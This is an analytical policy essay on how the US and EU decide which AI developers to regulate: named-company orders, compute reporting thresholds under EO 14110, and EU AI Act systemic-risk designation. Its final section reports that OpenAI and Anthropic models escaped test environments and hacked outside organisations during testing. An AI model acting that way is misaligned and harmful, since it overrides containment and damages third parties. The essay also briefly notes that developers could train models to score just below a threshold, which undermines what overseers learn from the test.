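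The threshold is hard to determine because the order makes the tests classified and leaves the decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). "Advanced cyber capabilities" count, and skill at designing a pathogen presumably does not, but the text contains no score, named benchmark or amount of computation. It also has no criteria for choosing trusted partners, as the law firm A&O Shearman pointed out in *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. The order is also unclear about models that a developer does not plan to release, since the 30 days count back from a planned release.

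Officials finished the framework on time, at the start of August, but decided not to publish it, although the order had made only the tests and the threshold secret. When Axios asked about the other parts, an official replied that their being unclassified did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The White House briefed a selected group instead. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among those who reviewed the framework. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Semafor had noted beforehand that any company not at the meeting would have to decide whether to join a scheme it had not seen.

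A published hacking test would reveal to foreign governments what the NSA can measure, and developers could train a model to score just below the threshold. These risks justify hiding the test questions and perhaps the threshold. They are a much weaker reason for not telling small developers how to apply or how the government chooses its trusted partners. In practice, everything except the final classified decision depends on which companies the government has selected.

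In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says the administration is "regularly preventing" releases on "unspecified criteria". "Regularly" is debatable, but the complaint about criteria is fair. Neither the June order nor the two letters Commerce sent Anthropic at the start and end of the episode gave other developers a standard they could apply to their own models.

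### Investigating a company under a general law

A government can also pursue a particular company under a law that doesn't name any company. The FTC, which brought the monopoly case against Meta, can investigate unfair or deceptive practices across most of the economy. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

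The FTC still chooses whom to investigate, so it could use this power to favour or harass particular companies. But the duty not to mislead customers already applies to every competitor. If xAI or an unknown start-up misled customers about its safeguards, the FTC would not need to add it to a list before acting. The company could look up what the law forbids and dispute the charge in court.

The law concerns how companies treat consumers, so it would be a poor tool against a developer that had a dangerous model in its own data centre, sold nobody access to it and made no false statements about it.

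### What governments gain and lose by naming companies

Speed is the best argument for naming companies. Commerce acted three days after Fable's release, and the models were offline within hours. No legislature could have written a definition in that time. Naming a company also spares other developers, such as university laboratories, from needing a lawyer to determine whether the order covers them. The terms can also fit the case. Commerce could release Mythos to operators of critical infrastructure while keeping Fable offline, and Anthropic could fix the specific weakness that Amazon had found.

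Addressing an order to a named company avoids less of the work of defining terms than it seems to. Commerce did not have to define a frontier model, but lawyers immediately began arguing about the meaning of "export" and "release". The order also affected many people outside the company, because Fable's ordinary users lost access along with anyone who might have abused it.

Favouritism is the more serious worry. Earlier in 2026 the government had tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", an attempt that Lawfare called legally dubious. Spencer Fane notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick addressed the letter ending the controls to Anthropic's chief compute officer rather than its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom the administration had targeted. This doesn't prove that hostility caused the June order, and officials were also cautious about OpenAI's next model. But when the government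 publishes no criteria, outsiders can't tell an honest decision from a vindictive one, and every developer has a reason to stay on good terms with whoever is in office.

Some of these problems can be avoided without losing much speed. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. Americans for Responsible Innovation would let emergency orders take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless officials went to court.

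### When Congress names a company

Congress faces a limit that Commerce did not. The US Constitution forbids both Congress and the states to pass bills of attainder, which are laws that declare identifiable people guilty and punish them without a trial. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a law that cut off the salaries of three named government employees whom members of Congress had accused of subversion.

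A law that names someone is a bill of attainder only if it also punishes them. To decide whether it does, judges consider whether the burden resembles a traditional punishment, such as imprisonment, banishment or confiscation, whether it reasonably serves a purpose other than punishment, and whether the record shows that legislators wanted to punish.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, tested this limit. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that named both companies and would ban TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance sold it. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington had no doubt that the law singled them out, but it held that a forced sale was not a punishment. An owner who has to sell still gets paid, unlike one whose property the state confiscates. The judges accepted that the law aimed to prevent future harm by stopping the Chinese government from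 collecting Americans' data or manipulating what they watched, and they found no clear sign that Congress had meant to punish ByteDance. The Supreme Court upheld the law against a free-speech challenge in January 2025 without ruling on the attainder question.

By this reasoning, Congress could probably require OpenAI and Anthropic by name to accept safety inspections. A court would be much more likely to strike down a law that permanently barred one of them from training models because of a past accident. The constitutional ban on bills of attainder would have done little to help Anthropic in June, because courts have generally applied it to legislatures and not to agencies. The customer who sued argued instead that Commerce had exceeded the powers Congress gave it.

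The TikTok law also sensibly let the president add other large apps controlled by a foreign adversary, after giving public notice and reporting to Congress. An AI law could likewise name today's leading developers, so that their duties begin at once, and set out a test for adding later ones. The government would still have to use these powers. President Trump put off enforcing the TikTok law for a year, even though Congress had named TikTok explicitly.

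### A familiar leader and an unfamiliar one

A reasonably long list of named companies is likely to still cover the leader when one known company overtakes another. In all seven changes of company at the top of Epoch AI's index up to the end of 2025, the old leader and the new one had both signed the White House commitments. An order to a single company works less well because it doesn't cover the others. The controls on Anthropic were only two weeks old when OpenAI was ready to launch a model that worried the same government, and officials had to make a second arrangement on different terms. They could do so because they already knew OpenAI and had seen the model. When the companies are familiar, the main drawback of single-company orders is that officials have to bargain repeatedly, and the terms may depend on who is bargaining.

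Newcomers are harder to cover by naming companies. xAI had money, a famous founder and plenty of publicity, yet it took ten months to appear on an official list. A company with forty employees and a cheap new training method might not appear on one until after it had released its model. The June order should in principle cover such a company, since the order's threshold depends on a model's ability, but it relies on the company to come forward. A small developer that has never seen the framework may not realise that its model is near the threshold.

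If such a company released its model without asking, Commerce could send it a letter within days, as it did to Anthropic. This would work if the company was American and ran the model on its own servers. A developer in Hangzhou could ignore the letter. A letter would also be nearly useless for an open-weight model, because by then thousands of people would have copies. Export rules also exempt software that is already widely available. The *Harvard Law Review* essay says Anthropic could plausibly have claimed this exemption for Fable. The exemption would fit freely downloadable weights even better.

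## Compute reporting under the 2023 US executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three months after seven companies made their commitments at the White House. Section 4.2 required reports from any company that was training, or planning to train, a model with more than a set amount of computation. The order named no developers, so a little-known start-up above that threshold would have had the same duty to report as OpenAI.

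### What developers had to report

The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), set three reporting thresholds. The main one covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, had a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, presumably because a fairly small model of that kind could help someone design a pathogen. The third threshold covered clusters of linked machines capable of 10^20 operations per second. Anyone who acquired, built or owned such a cluster had to report its location and computing power.

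A cluster exactly at that threshold, running at its theoretical top speed, would perform 10^26 operations in just under twelve days. It would need about 320,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, based on the chip speed in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, according to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* The hardware threshold, like the main one for models, was well above what companies were using in 2023.

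A company with a model above the compute threshold had to describe its current and planned training, who owned and held the model's weights, and how it protected the training and the weights from intruders. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something harmful. Until the government published testing guidance, these included any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing events and self-replication, but a company that had run no such tests had no results to report.

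On 26 January 2024 the Commerce Department sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified as building or planning such models. This first round depended on officials knowing which companies to ask. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a draft rule published in the Federal Register that September, would have required companies to come forward themselves. A developer would have emailed Commerce every quarter about any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to start within six months. Commerce would then have sent detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The duty would have applied to Americans, to organisations set up under American law and to anyone located in the United States. Commerce intended to cover biological models in a separate survey.

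The Commerce Department thought that between zero and 15 companies were above the reporting thresholds for models and computing clusters. It estimated the total burden on new respondents at 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies shared that equally, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or about two months of one employee's time.

President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025 (Caputo, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, 2025). The next month xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies as the first model in its data above 10^26. As far as the public record shows, no company released a model above the main threshold while the order was in force. Officials could still have learned through the order about models in training, which presumably included Grok-3.

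Another president could require the reports again. The Commerce Department's power to demand them came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government collect information about industries that matter to national defence, and revoking the order did not change that act.

### Why the order counted operations

A developer can estimate compute before training starts, so a regulator can ask about security before there are any weights to steal. Heim and Koessler argue that the estimate should be fairly accurate because a large training run uses tens of thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars, so companies have to plan it carefully anyway.

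A company that rents out chips can also check the amount of computation without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. Because computation is expensive, a compute threshold automatically exempts most small developers, including most university departments. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, though they admit that the rental price they assume is optimistic.

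A reporting rule based on computation doesn't require regulators to guess who will train the next important model, but it does assume that computation is linked to danger. More computation generally makes a model better at predicting text, better prediction tends to bring more abilities, and more abilities can do more harm. Researchers have measured the first relationship closely enough to describe it with "scaling laws", but the other two are looser. Heim and Koessler, who support compute thresholds, call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

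Ball and Ramakrishnan found nothing in the research literature to suggest that models become catastrophically dangerous at the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. They describe the same number in California's SB 1047 as a rough way to catch the generation after GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold was about five times the compute used to train the best model available when Biden signed the order.

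### Working out the figure for DeepSeek-V3

For most language models, anyone who knows two numbers can estimate the training compute:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

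DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model underneath R1, gives both numbers. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about a thirtieth of the order's main threshold, and also below the European threshold of 10^25. Even if the further training that turned V3 into R1 had doubled the total, R1 would still have been at about a fifteenth of the order's threshold when it became the second-best model in the world.

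DeepSeek could not have reached the order's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations with this design just by training on more text. A model with 37 billion active parameters would need about 450 trillion tokens to reach it, and Caputo cites an estimate that all the text available in the world comes to about 300 trillion.

### What the count leaves out

The formula covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In 2023 this was nearly all of training. Developers have since found several other ways to improve a model, and some of them barely add to the count.

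Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 owe part of their ability to the computation they do while answering each question, which the reporting threshold doesn't count because it covers only training. The smaller versions are even further below the threshold. Epoch AI thinks o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably all trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 came out.

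Regulators also have to decide whether to count the training compute used in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training rewards the good ones. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. They argued that later stages usually added only about 1% and that developers repeat them too often for measuring each one to be practical. This advice was sensible in May 2024 but soon became outdated. By July 2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put the share of these later stages at 10% to 20% and expected it to grow. Transformer reported later that year that their cost was becoming comparable to that of pre-training.

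Commerce's draft counted reinforcement learning as training, but it applied to any single "training run" above 10^26 operations and did not explain whether separate stages should be added together. A developer who spent 6 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and the same again on reinforcement learning would have exceeded the threshold only if the two stages were added together. The order itself had referred to the computation used to train a model, which fits adding them together better than counting them separately.

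Epoch AI believes that GPT-5's final training run used less computation than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had put its effort into the later stages of training. Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 operations. If that estimate is right, GPT-5 was below the order's threshold of 10^26 operations when it became the top model on Epoch's index in August 2025. The estimate is uncertain because Epoch infers such figures from benchmark scores when a company publishes too little, and its tests of the method found an average error of a factor of 2.2. An error of that size could put GPT-4.5 at 1.4 × 10^26, and some other outside estimates are higher still.

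The final training run is also a small part of the computation a company uses to develop a model. Epoch AI finds that most of OpenAI's computation in 2024 went to experiments, which no threshold based on a single model would count.

Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, lets a developer benefit from someone else's computation. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 along with six small models, which it had made by training open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on R1's answers. The small models gained much of R1's reasoning ability with very little extra computation, and nobody would have counted R1's training in their compute totals.

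It is also unclear whether training compute includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, as when a developer has one model write millions of practice problems for another. An explanatory passage in the EU's AI Act includes it. Commerce's draft defined training as a process by which a model "learns from data", which on a plain reading excludes the compute used to produce that data.

Counting computation also raises more mundane difficulties. Large runs often fail partway through, and engineers restart them from a saved copy. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the lost work should count, and whether a developer should include an experimental technique that used a lot of computation but improved nothing. An agency could settle each question in a page of guidance, but it would have to keep issuing more guidance, and several American states using the same threshold might answer differently.

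A compute threshold also applies to models one at a time, while many products combine several models with other software. A company could build a very capable system out of ten models that are each well below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise another case, which was more unusual when they wrote than it is now. A developer uses a model above the threshold to discover a much more efficient design, then uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. It isn't obvious whether the second model should count.

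This gives companies room to choose how they count compute. Toner and Fist compare the reporting threshold to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led people to split large payments into smaller ones. Heim and Koessler reply that a compute threshold is hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute will usually get a worse model. They are right about the computation itself, but changing how it is counted is much easier, and a company just above the threshold would have good reason to try.

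### Whether a crude filter is enough

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, published a critique of compute thresholds in 2024. According to Heim and Koessler, Hooker doubts that training compute is a good stand-in for risk and warns that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept that some of these challenges are real but think Hooker misunderstands what the thresholds are for.

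In their view, a compute threshold should be an "initial filter" that picks out the models that deserve a closer look. Tests of what those models can do would then determine which precautions the developer must take. The amount of compute alone would almost never decide whether a company could release a model. They compare this to American environmental regulation, where officials first check whether a contaminant's concentration is above a set level and carry out a full risk assessment only if it is.

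Executive Order 14110 mostly fits this description. Companies whose models crossed the compute threshold had to answer questions, so a company with a harmless model would have lost some staff time. The reply is a convincing answer to the objection that compute thresholds cover too many models.

Using compute thresholds as a first filter does less to answer the criticism that they miss dangerous models. Further testing can clear a harmless model that the filter caught, but a dangerous model that the filter let through won't be tested at all. Heim and Koessler say other rules would partly deal with dangerous models that use little compute. The lower threshold for biological models was one such rule, but it worked only because officials already knew which kind of small model to worry about. In their paper, which first appeared four months before OpenAI released o1, Heim and Koessler also expected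 the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually.

The gap may be smaller for rich companies than it looked in 2025. Transformer argued that year that developers had paused the growth of pre-training because they were temporarily short of chips and because reinforcement learning was, for the moment, a cheaper way to improve models. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that the next run of 10^27 operations would probably come in 2027. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who oppose compute thresholds, concede that the most powerful models of the next few years will probably exceed any threshold set in 2025, but they expect many ordinary models to exceed it too.

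### Fixed and relative thresholds

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) forecasts how many models that would be. It assumes that the world's total computation for AI will grow about fourfold a year and that developers will spend 30% to 40% of it on training models for release. It divides this training computation among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives the median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

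| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| All models above 10^25 by the end of the year | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| All models above 10^26 by the end of the year | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

The last row shows a relative threshold, which rises as the largest training run grows. Under one version, a regulator would look up the largest run every three months and require reports on any new model that used at least a tenth as much computation. The number of models covered stays about the same each year, so an agency would know how many staff to hire.

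The contrast is smaller than it looks in the table, because the first two rows are running totals and the third counts only new models. Subtracting the 2027 median from the 2028 median gives about 34 new models above 10^26 in 2028. That is still more than double the 15 for the relative threshold, and the gap was widening.

A month later, Epoch AI forecast about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. The two forecasts agree fairly well, but both draw on Epoch's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

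These predictions are surprisingly hard to check against what happened. Epoch AI's public list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations has 33 entries, the newest from mid-2025, and Epoch could not rule out another 22 models. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, an estimate Epoch labels speculative. In a summary from the second half of 2026, Epoch still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. Nobody may have trained a larger model since, but spending on chips is growing so fast that it is more likely companies have stopped publishing enough for outsiders to tell. A reporting rule would have given the government a count of these models, which the public now lacks.

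A relative threshold needs such reports even more, since a regulator can't set it without knowing the size of the largest run. It can also exempt capable models when one company uses far more compute than the rest. At the end of 2024, the largest run on Epoch's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 operations. A threshold at a tenth of the largest run would have been 5 × 10^24, just above DeepSeek-V3. xAI's Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25 at the next update. By Epoch's estimate, that is more than the training compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model with which Anthropic overtook DeepSeek in the same month Grok-3 came out. Later models of that size would have been exempt from reporting because xAI had trained a much larger one, although they were no less capable than before.

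A wider band would have avoided both problems. Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold at about one-thirtieth of the largest training run's compute. V3 would have exceeded it in December 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have exceeded it even after Grok-3 raised it. They expect this threshold to cover 20 to 24 new models a year, only about eight more than a threshold at one-tenth.

The order required Commerce to update its thresholds regularly, and Heim and Koessler give good reasons for moving them in either direction. More efficient training is a reason to lower them. Epoch AI finds that the abilities of frontier models are likely to be widely available within a year, in open models small enough to run on a personal computer. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise the thresholds, at least if crossing them brings expensive obligations. The computation a dollar buys doubles about every two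 years, so a run that cost $70 million in 2024 might cost under $20 million in 2028, and many more companies could afford one.

The case for a lower compute threshold is stronger when a rule only requires reports. Based on the Commerce Department's estimate of the burden, covering even a few dozen more companies would cost less than one heavily contested regulatory lawsuit. The argument would be different if companies above the threshold had to wait for permission to train.

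### Which new leaders would have had to report

Compute reporting works best for detecting well-funded newcomers. Under the draft rule, xAI would have had to notify Commerce of Grok-3's training run up to six months ahead, even if no one there had been following Elon Musk's plans. The cluster threshold could have given even earlier warning, because a company has to assemble its chips before it can train on them.

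Unusually, the order also covered a leader that kept its best model internal. Its reporting duties applied once a developer trained a model, or even planned to, whether or not the model was released. Anthropic would have had to report its unreleased Model 2 if training took more than 10^26 operations. Officials would learn less from the reports about a lead that came from running existing models on a larger scale. They would at least know about the chips, because a cluster counted under the hardware threshold whatever its owner used it for. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A measure of operations per second would reflect only the smaller increase.

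The reporting rule should in principle work the same whichever of the known companies leads, since all of them train very large models. In 2025, however, its threshold of 10^26 operations may have been too high to cover the actual leaders for much of the year. On Epoch's estimates, xAI was the only company clearly above the threshold by the middle of that year, and it never held first place on the capabilities index. OpenAI and Google did, but none of their listed models has an estimate above the threshold, and several have no estimate.

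An American company that planned to publish its weights would have had to report on the same terms as any other, and to do so before publication, while officials could still act. Someone who downloaded those weights and improved them with a little extra training would probably not have had to report, and neither would a foreign developer working abroad. In October 2026, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model on Epoch's measure and was six to seven months behind the best closed models. The draft rule would not have applied to Z.ai however much computation it used, although the order also planned separate reports from American cloud companies about their foreign customers.

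Under the rule, even a low-budget American start-up that trained a model exactly like DeepSeek-V3 would have had no duty to tell Commerce anything. A threshold of 10^24 operations would have covered that start-up, though still not DeepSeek. Only 19 notable models in Kumar and Manning's data were above that level by 2023, so the extra paperwork would have been modest at first.

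## The EU AI Act: a compute presumption with a power to designate

The European Union's AI Act also uses a compute threshold, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, has two powers that Biden's order did not give the Commerce Department. It can apply the same rules to an individual model below the threshold, and it can regulate a developer in Hangzhou that offers its model to Europeans.

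The rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Most such models are in a lower tier, where the developer must document how the model works, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the usual threshold for this tier at 10^23 FLOP of training compute, for models that generate language, images or video. An upper tier covers models with "systemic risk", such as the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes human control. Developers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from hackers.

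### How a model enters the upper tier

Under the current legal text, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose AI model can be classified as having systemic risk in two ways. It may have "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or the Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to that. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities unless the developer proves otherwise.

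According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before starting a large run and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold.

In the notice, the developer can argue that its model is an exception, citing benchmark results or forecasts. The European Commission will not accept good safeguards as a reason, because in its view they help a developer comply with the upper tier's duties but do not remove a model from that tier. The duties apply while the Commission considers the developer's argument, and end only when it tells the developer that it agrees.

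A provider's most promising rebuttal is that its model is far behind the most advanced ones. The Commission treats "most advanced" as a moving standard, so a provider has a better case for a new model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 than it would have had for the same model in 2024. In Toner and Fist's terms, the Act applies the presumption at a fixed line but judges this rebuttal against a moving one.

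### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model that never reached 10^25 FLOP. It may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Either way it has to consider seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which appear in full in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*:

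1. the number of parameters;
2. the quality or size of the training data;
3. the computation used in training, or a substitute such as its cost, duration or energy use;
4. the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
5. benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use;
6. its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access;
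7. the number of registered end-users.

Only the sixth criterion has a numerical threshold, and the annex doesn't assign weights to the criteria. The Commission could therefore designate a model with modest capabilities that many European companies rely on, or a highly capable one with few users. A designated developer can request a reassessment once six months have passed, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision.

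If a developer's model crosses the threshold without the developer notifying the Commission, the Commission can also designate the model itself and fine the company. The duties then apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. For a model below the threshold, they apply only once the Commission informs the developer of its decision.

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. The Commission can also use this power to add benchmarks alongside the compute figure.

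### Counting the computation

The 2025 guidelines settle several questions that the American draft rule left open. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

All stages of training count together, including reinforcement learning. Training after release counts too, because the Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. Computation used to generate synthetic data counts if the developer keeps the data private, even for examples it discarded, but not if it publishes the data. Tests, failed experiments and research into more efficient training are exempt. The estimate should be accurate to within 30%.

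The most important exemption is for distillation, in which a company trains a model on a larger model's answers. The company does not have to count the computation used to train the larger model. This is practical, since the company may not know how much computation a competitor used, but it leaves open the cheapest known way to catch up with a leader.

The rules are less clear when a company distils its own model. Read literally, the exemption applies, but the Commission's broad view of what counts as one model suggests that it should not. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025) concludes that a smaller variant still counts as a general-purpose model if the larger one it came from did. By the same reasoning, a developer could not leave the upper tier just by selling a compressed version of its best system.

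### Companies that modify someone else's model

The European Commission regards a company that modifies another's model as the new provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Thousands of companies adapt models that others have trained, and it would be unreasonable to treat them all as developers. As a guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third as much computation as the original training. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model in the upper tier.

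If the original model had systemic risk and the modifier meets this test, the new model is automatically in the upper tier too. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test and calls the rule mainly forward-looking.

The fraction produces odd results for very large models. Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations and spends another 10^26 on improving it. The extra training alone is ten times the threshold for systemic risk, but it is only a quarter of the original, so the company is not presumed to be a provider. Removing a model's safety training takes very little computation, so someone who does only that falls even further below the fraction. The fraction is only a guide, so the Commission could still argue in either case that the model had changed significantly, but it would first have to identify whoever modified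 it.

### Open-weight and foreign developers

The Act excuses open-weight developers from some duties in the lower tier. They do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. They still need the copyright policy and the summary of training data. The exemption requires a free licence, so one that bans commercial use or charges an extra fee above a certain number of users does not qualify. Developers of models with systemic risk, the upper tier, have the full set of duties whether or not they publish the weights.

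Foreign developers have the same duties as European ones if they place a model on the EU market. Uploading it to a public site where Europeans can download it is enough, even if the download is free. A developer can avoid these duties by clearly excluding the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the provider and takes on the duties. The Commission can then hold that company responsible, though it may know very little about how the model was trained.

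Chinese providers have complied poorly with one easily checked duty, publishing a summary of their training data. Around the time enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek or Alibaba. Some of these omissions may be legal, because models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but these companies have also released newer models.

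### A small foreign company matches the leaders

Suppose a company of forty people in Singapore trains a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes the weights under a free licence, and the model turns out to match the best American ones. DeepSeek did something close to this in January 2025, before the rules applied.

The model is well above 10^23 FLOP and Europeans can download it, so it is in the lower tier from the first day. The company must provide a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. It does not have to notify anyone, because it has used less than a third of the computation that triggers the presumption. Even if the estimate were off by 30%, the model would still be below that threshold.

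Generating private synthetic data could add to the total, but probably not enough to reach the threshold. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to generate a token. The company would have to generate some 35 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

Read literally, Article 51 may already put the model in the upper tier, because "high impact capabilities" means capabilities that match those of the most advanced models, and this model's do. But under the Commission's guidelines, the company has no duty to notify on those grounds until a delegated act adds a benchmark or another indicator. It could reasonably wait for the Commission to designate the model.

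Officials would need evidence on the Annex XIII criteria, some of which is easy to get when a model's weights are open. They can download the model, count its parameters and run their own benchmarks. If the company has disclosed how many tokens it trained on, they can also estimate the training computation from the parameter and token counts. Reach is harder to show, because people who download a model do not register with its developer. The case for designation would rest almost entirely on test results, which should be enough, since the annex does not require a model to meet every criterion.

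If the company kept its weights private and sold access instead, the Commission might need to use its formal powers. It can demand information, and it can evaluate the model directly if the answers are insufficient or the Scientific Panel has raised an alert. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that an evaluation can extend to the source code and that a company that refuses faces a fine.

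Article 52 sets no deadline for designation. The Commission would have to test the model, hear the company's side and write a decision that could withstand a legal challenge, so two or three months would be fast. Models that reach first place on Epoch AI's index have typically held it for about seven weeks. A model might well have lost the lead by the time it was designated, though it would be just as dangerous as before. By then thousands of people would have copies, and the company would never have had a legal duty to assess systemic risks before publishing it.

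After designation, the company would lose its open-source exemptions and have to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission could demand a recall, but this would not remove copies already downloaded. It could also fine the company up to 3% of its annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to any company with sales below €500 million, so a start-up could in principle be fined more than its annual sales. The fine would be harder to collect from a company with no assets in Europe.

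### What the Commission has done so far

Before August 2026 the European Commission depended largely on cooperation. It held technical discussions with developers, and most of the relevant ones signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply, according to the Commission. But in March, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that an official from the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these companies, had complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public that spring, the Commission could not require the company to provide access. A spokesman told IAPP that the Commission would ensure access, if needed, once its powers began.

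It is unclear how many models developers have formally notified. There is also no well-documented case of the Commission designating a model below the threshold. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which would settle both questions, but no list was easy to find by December 2026.

The threshold was still 10^25 floating-point operations in the official text of 27 July 2026, even though the EU had just amended other parts of the Act. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) had described models with systemic risk as coming from a handful of companies. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that, by April 2026, tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold within months. Experts and several governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but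 it had not committed to doing so.

The Commission used its new powers within weeks of getting them. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. This is encouraging for a law that has to cope with unexpected leaders, because the group is much wider than the five or six companies that usually get official attention. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests did not go to every provider because officials had already been in close contact with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

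### The dispute over models in testing

The first serious enforcement case concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, the site for sharing models. Days later Anthropic said that its models had hacked three organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

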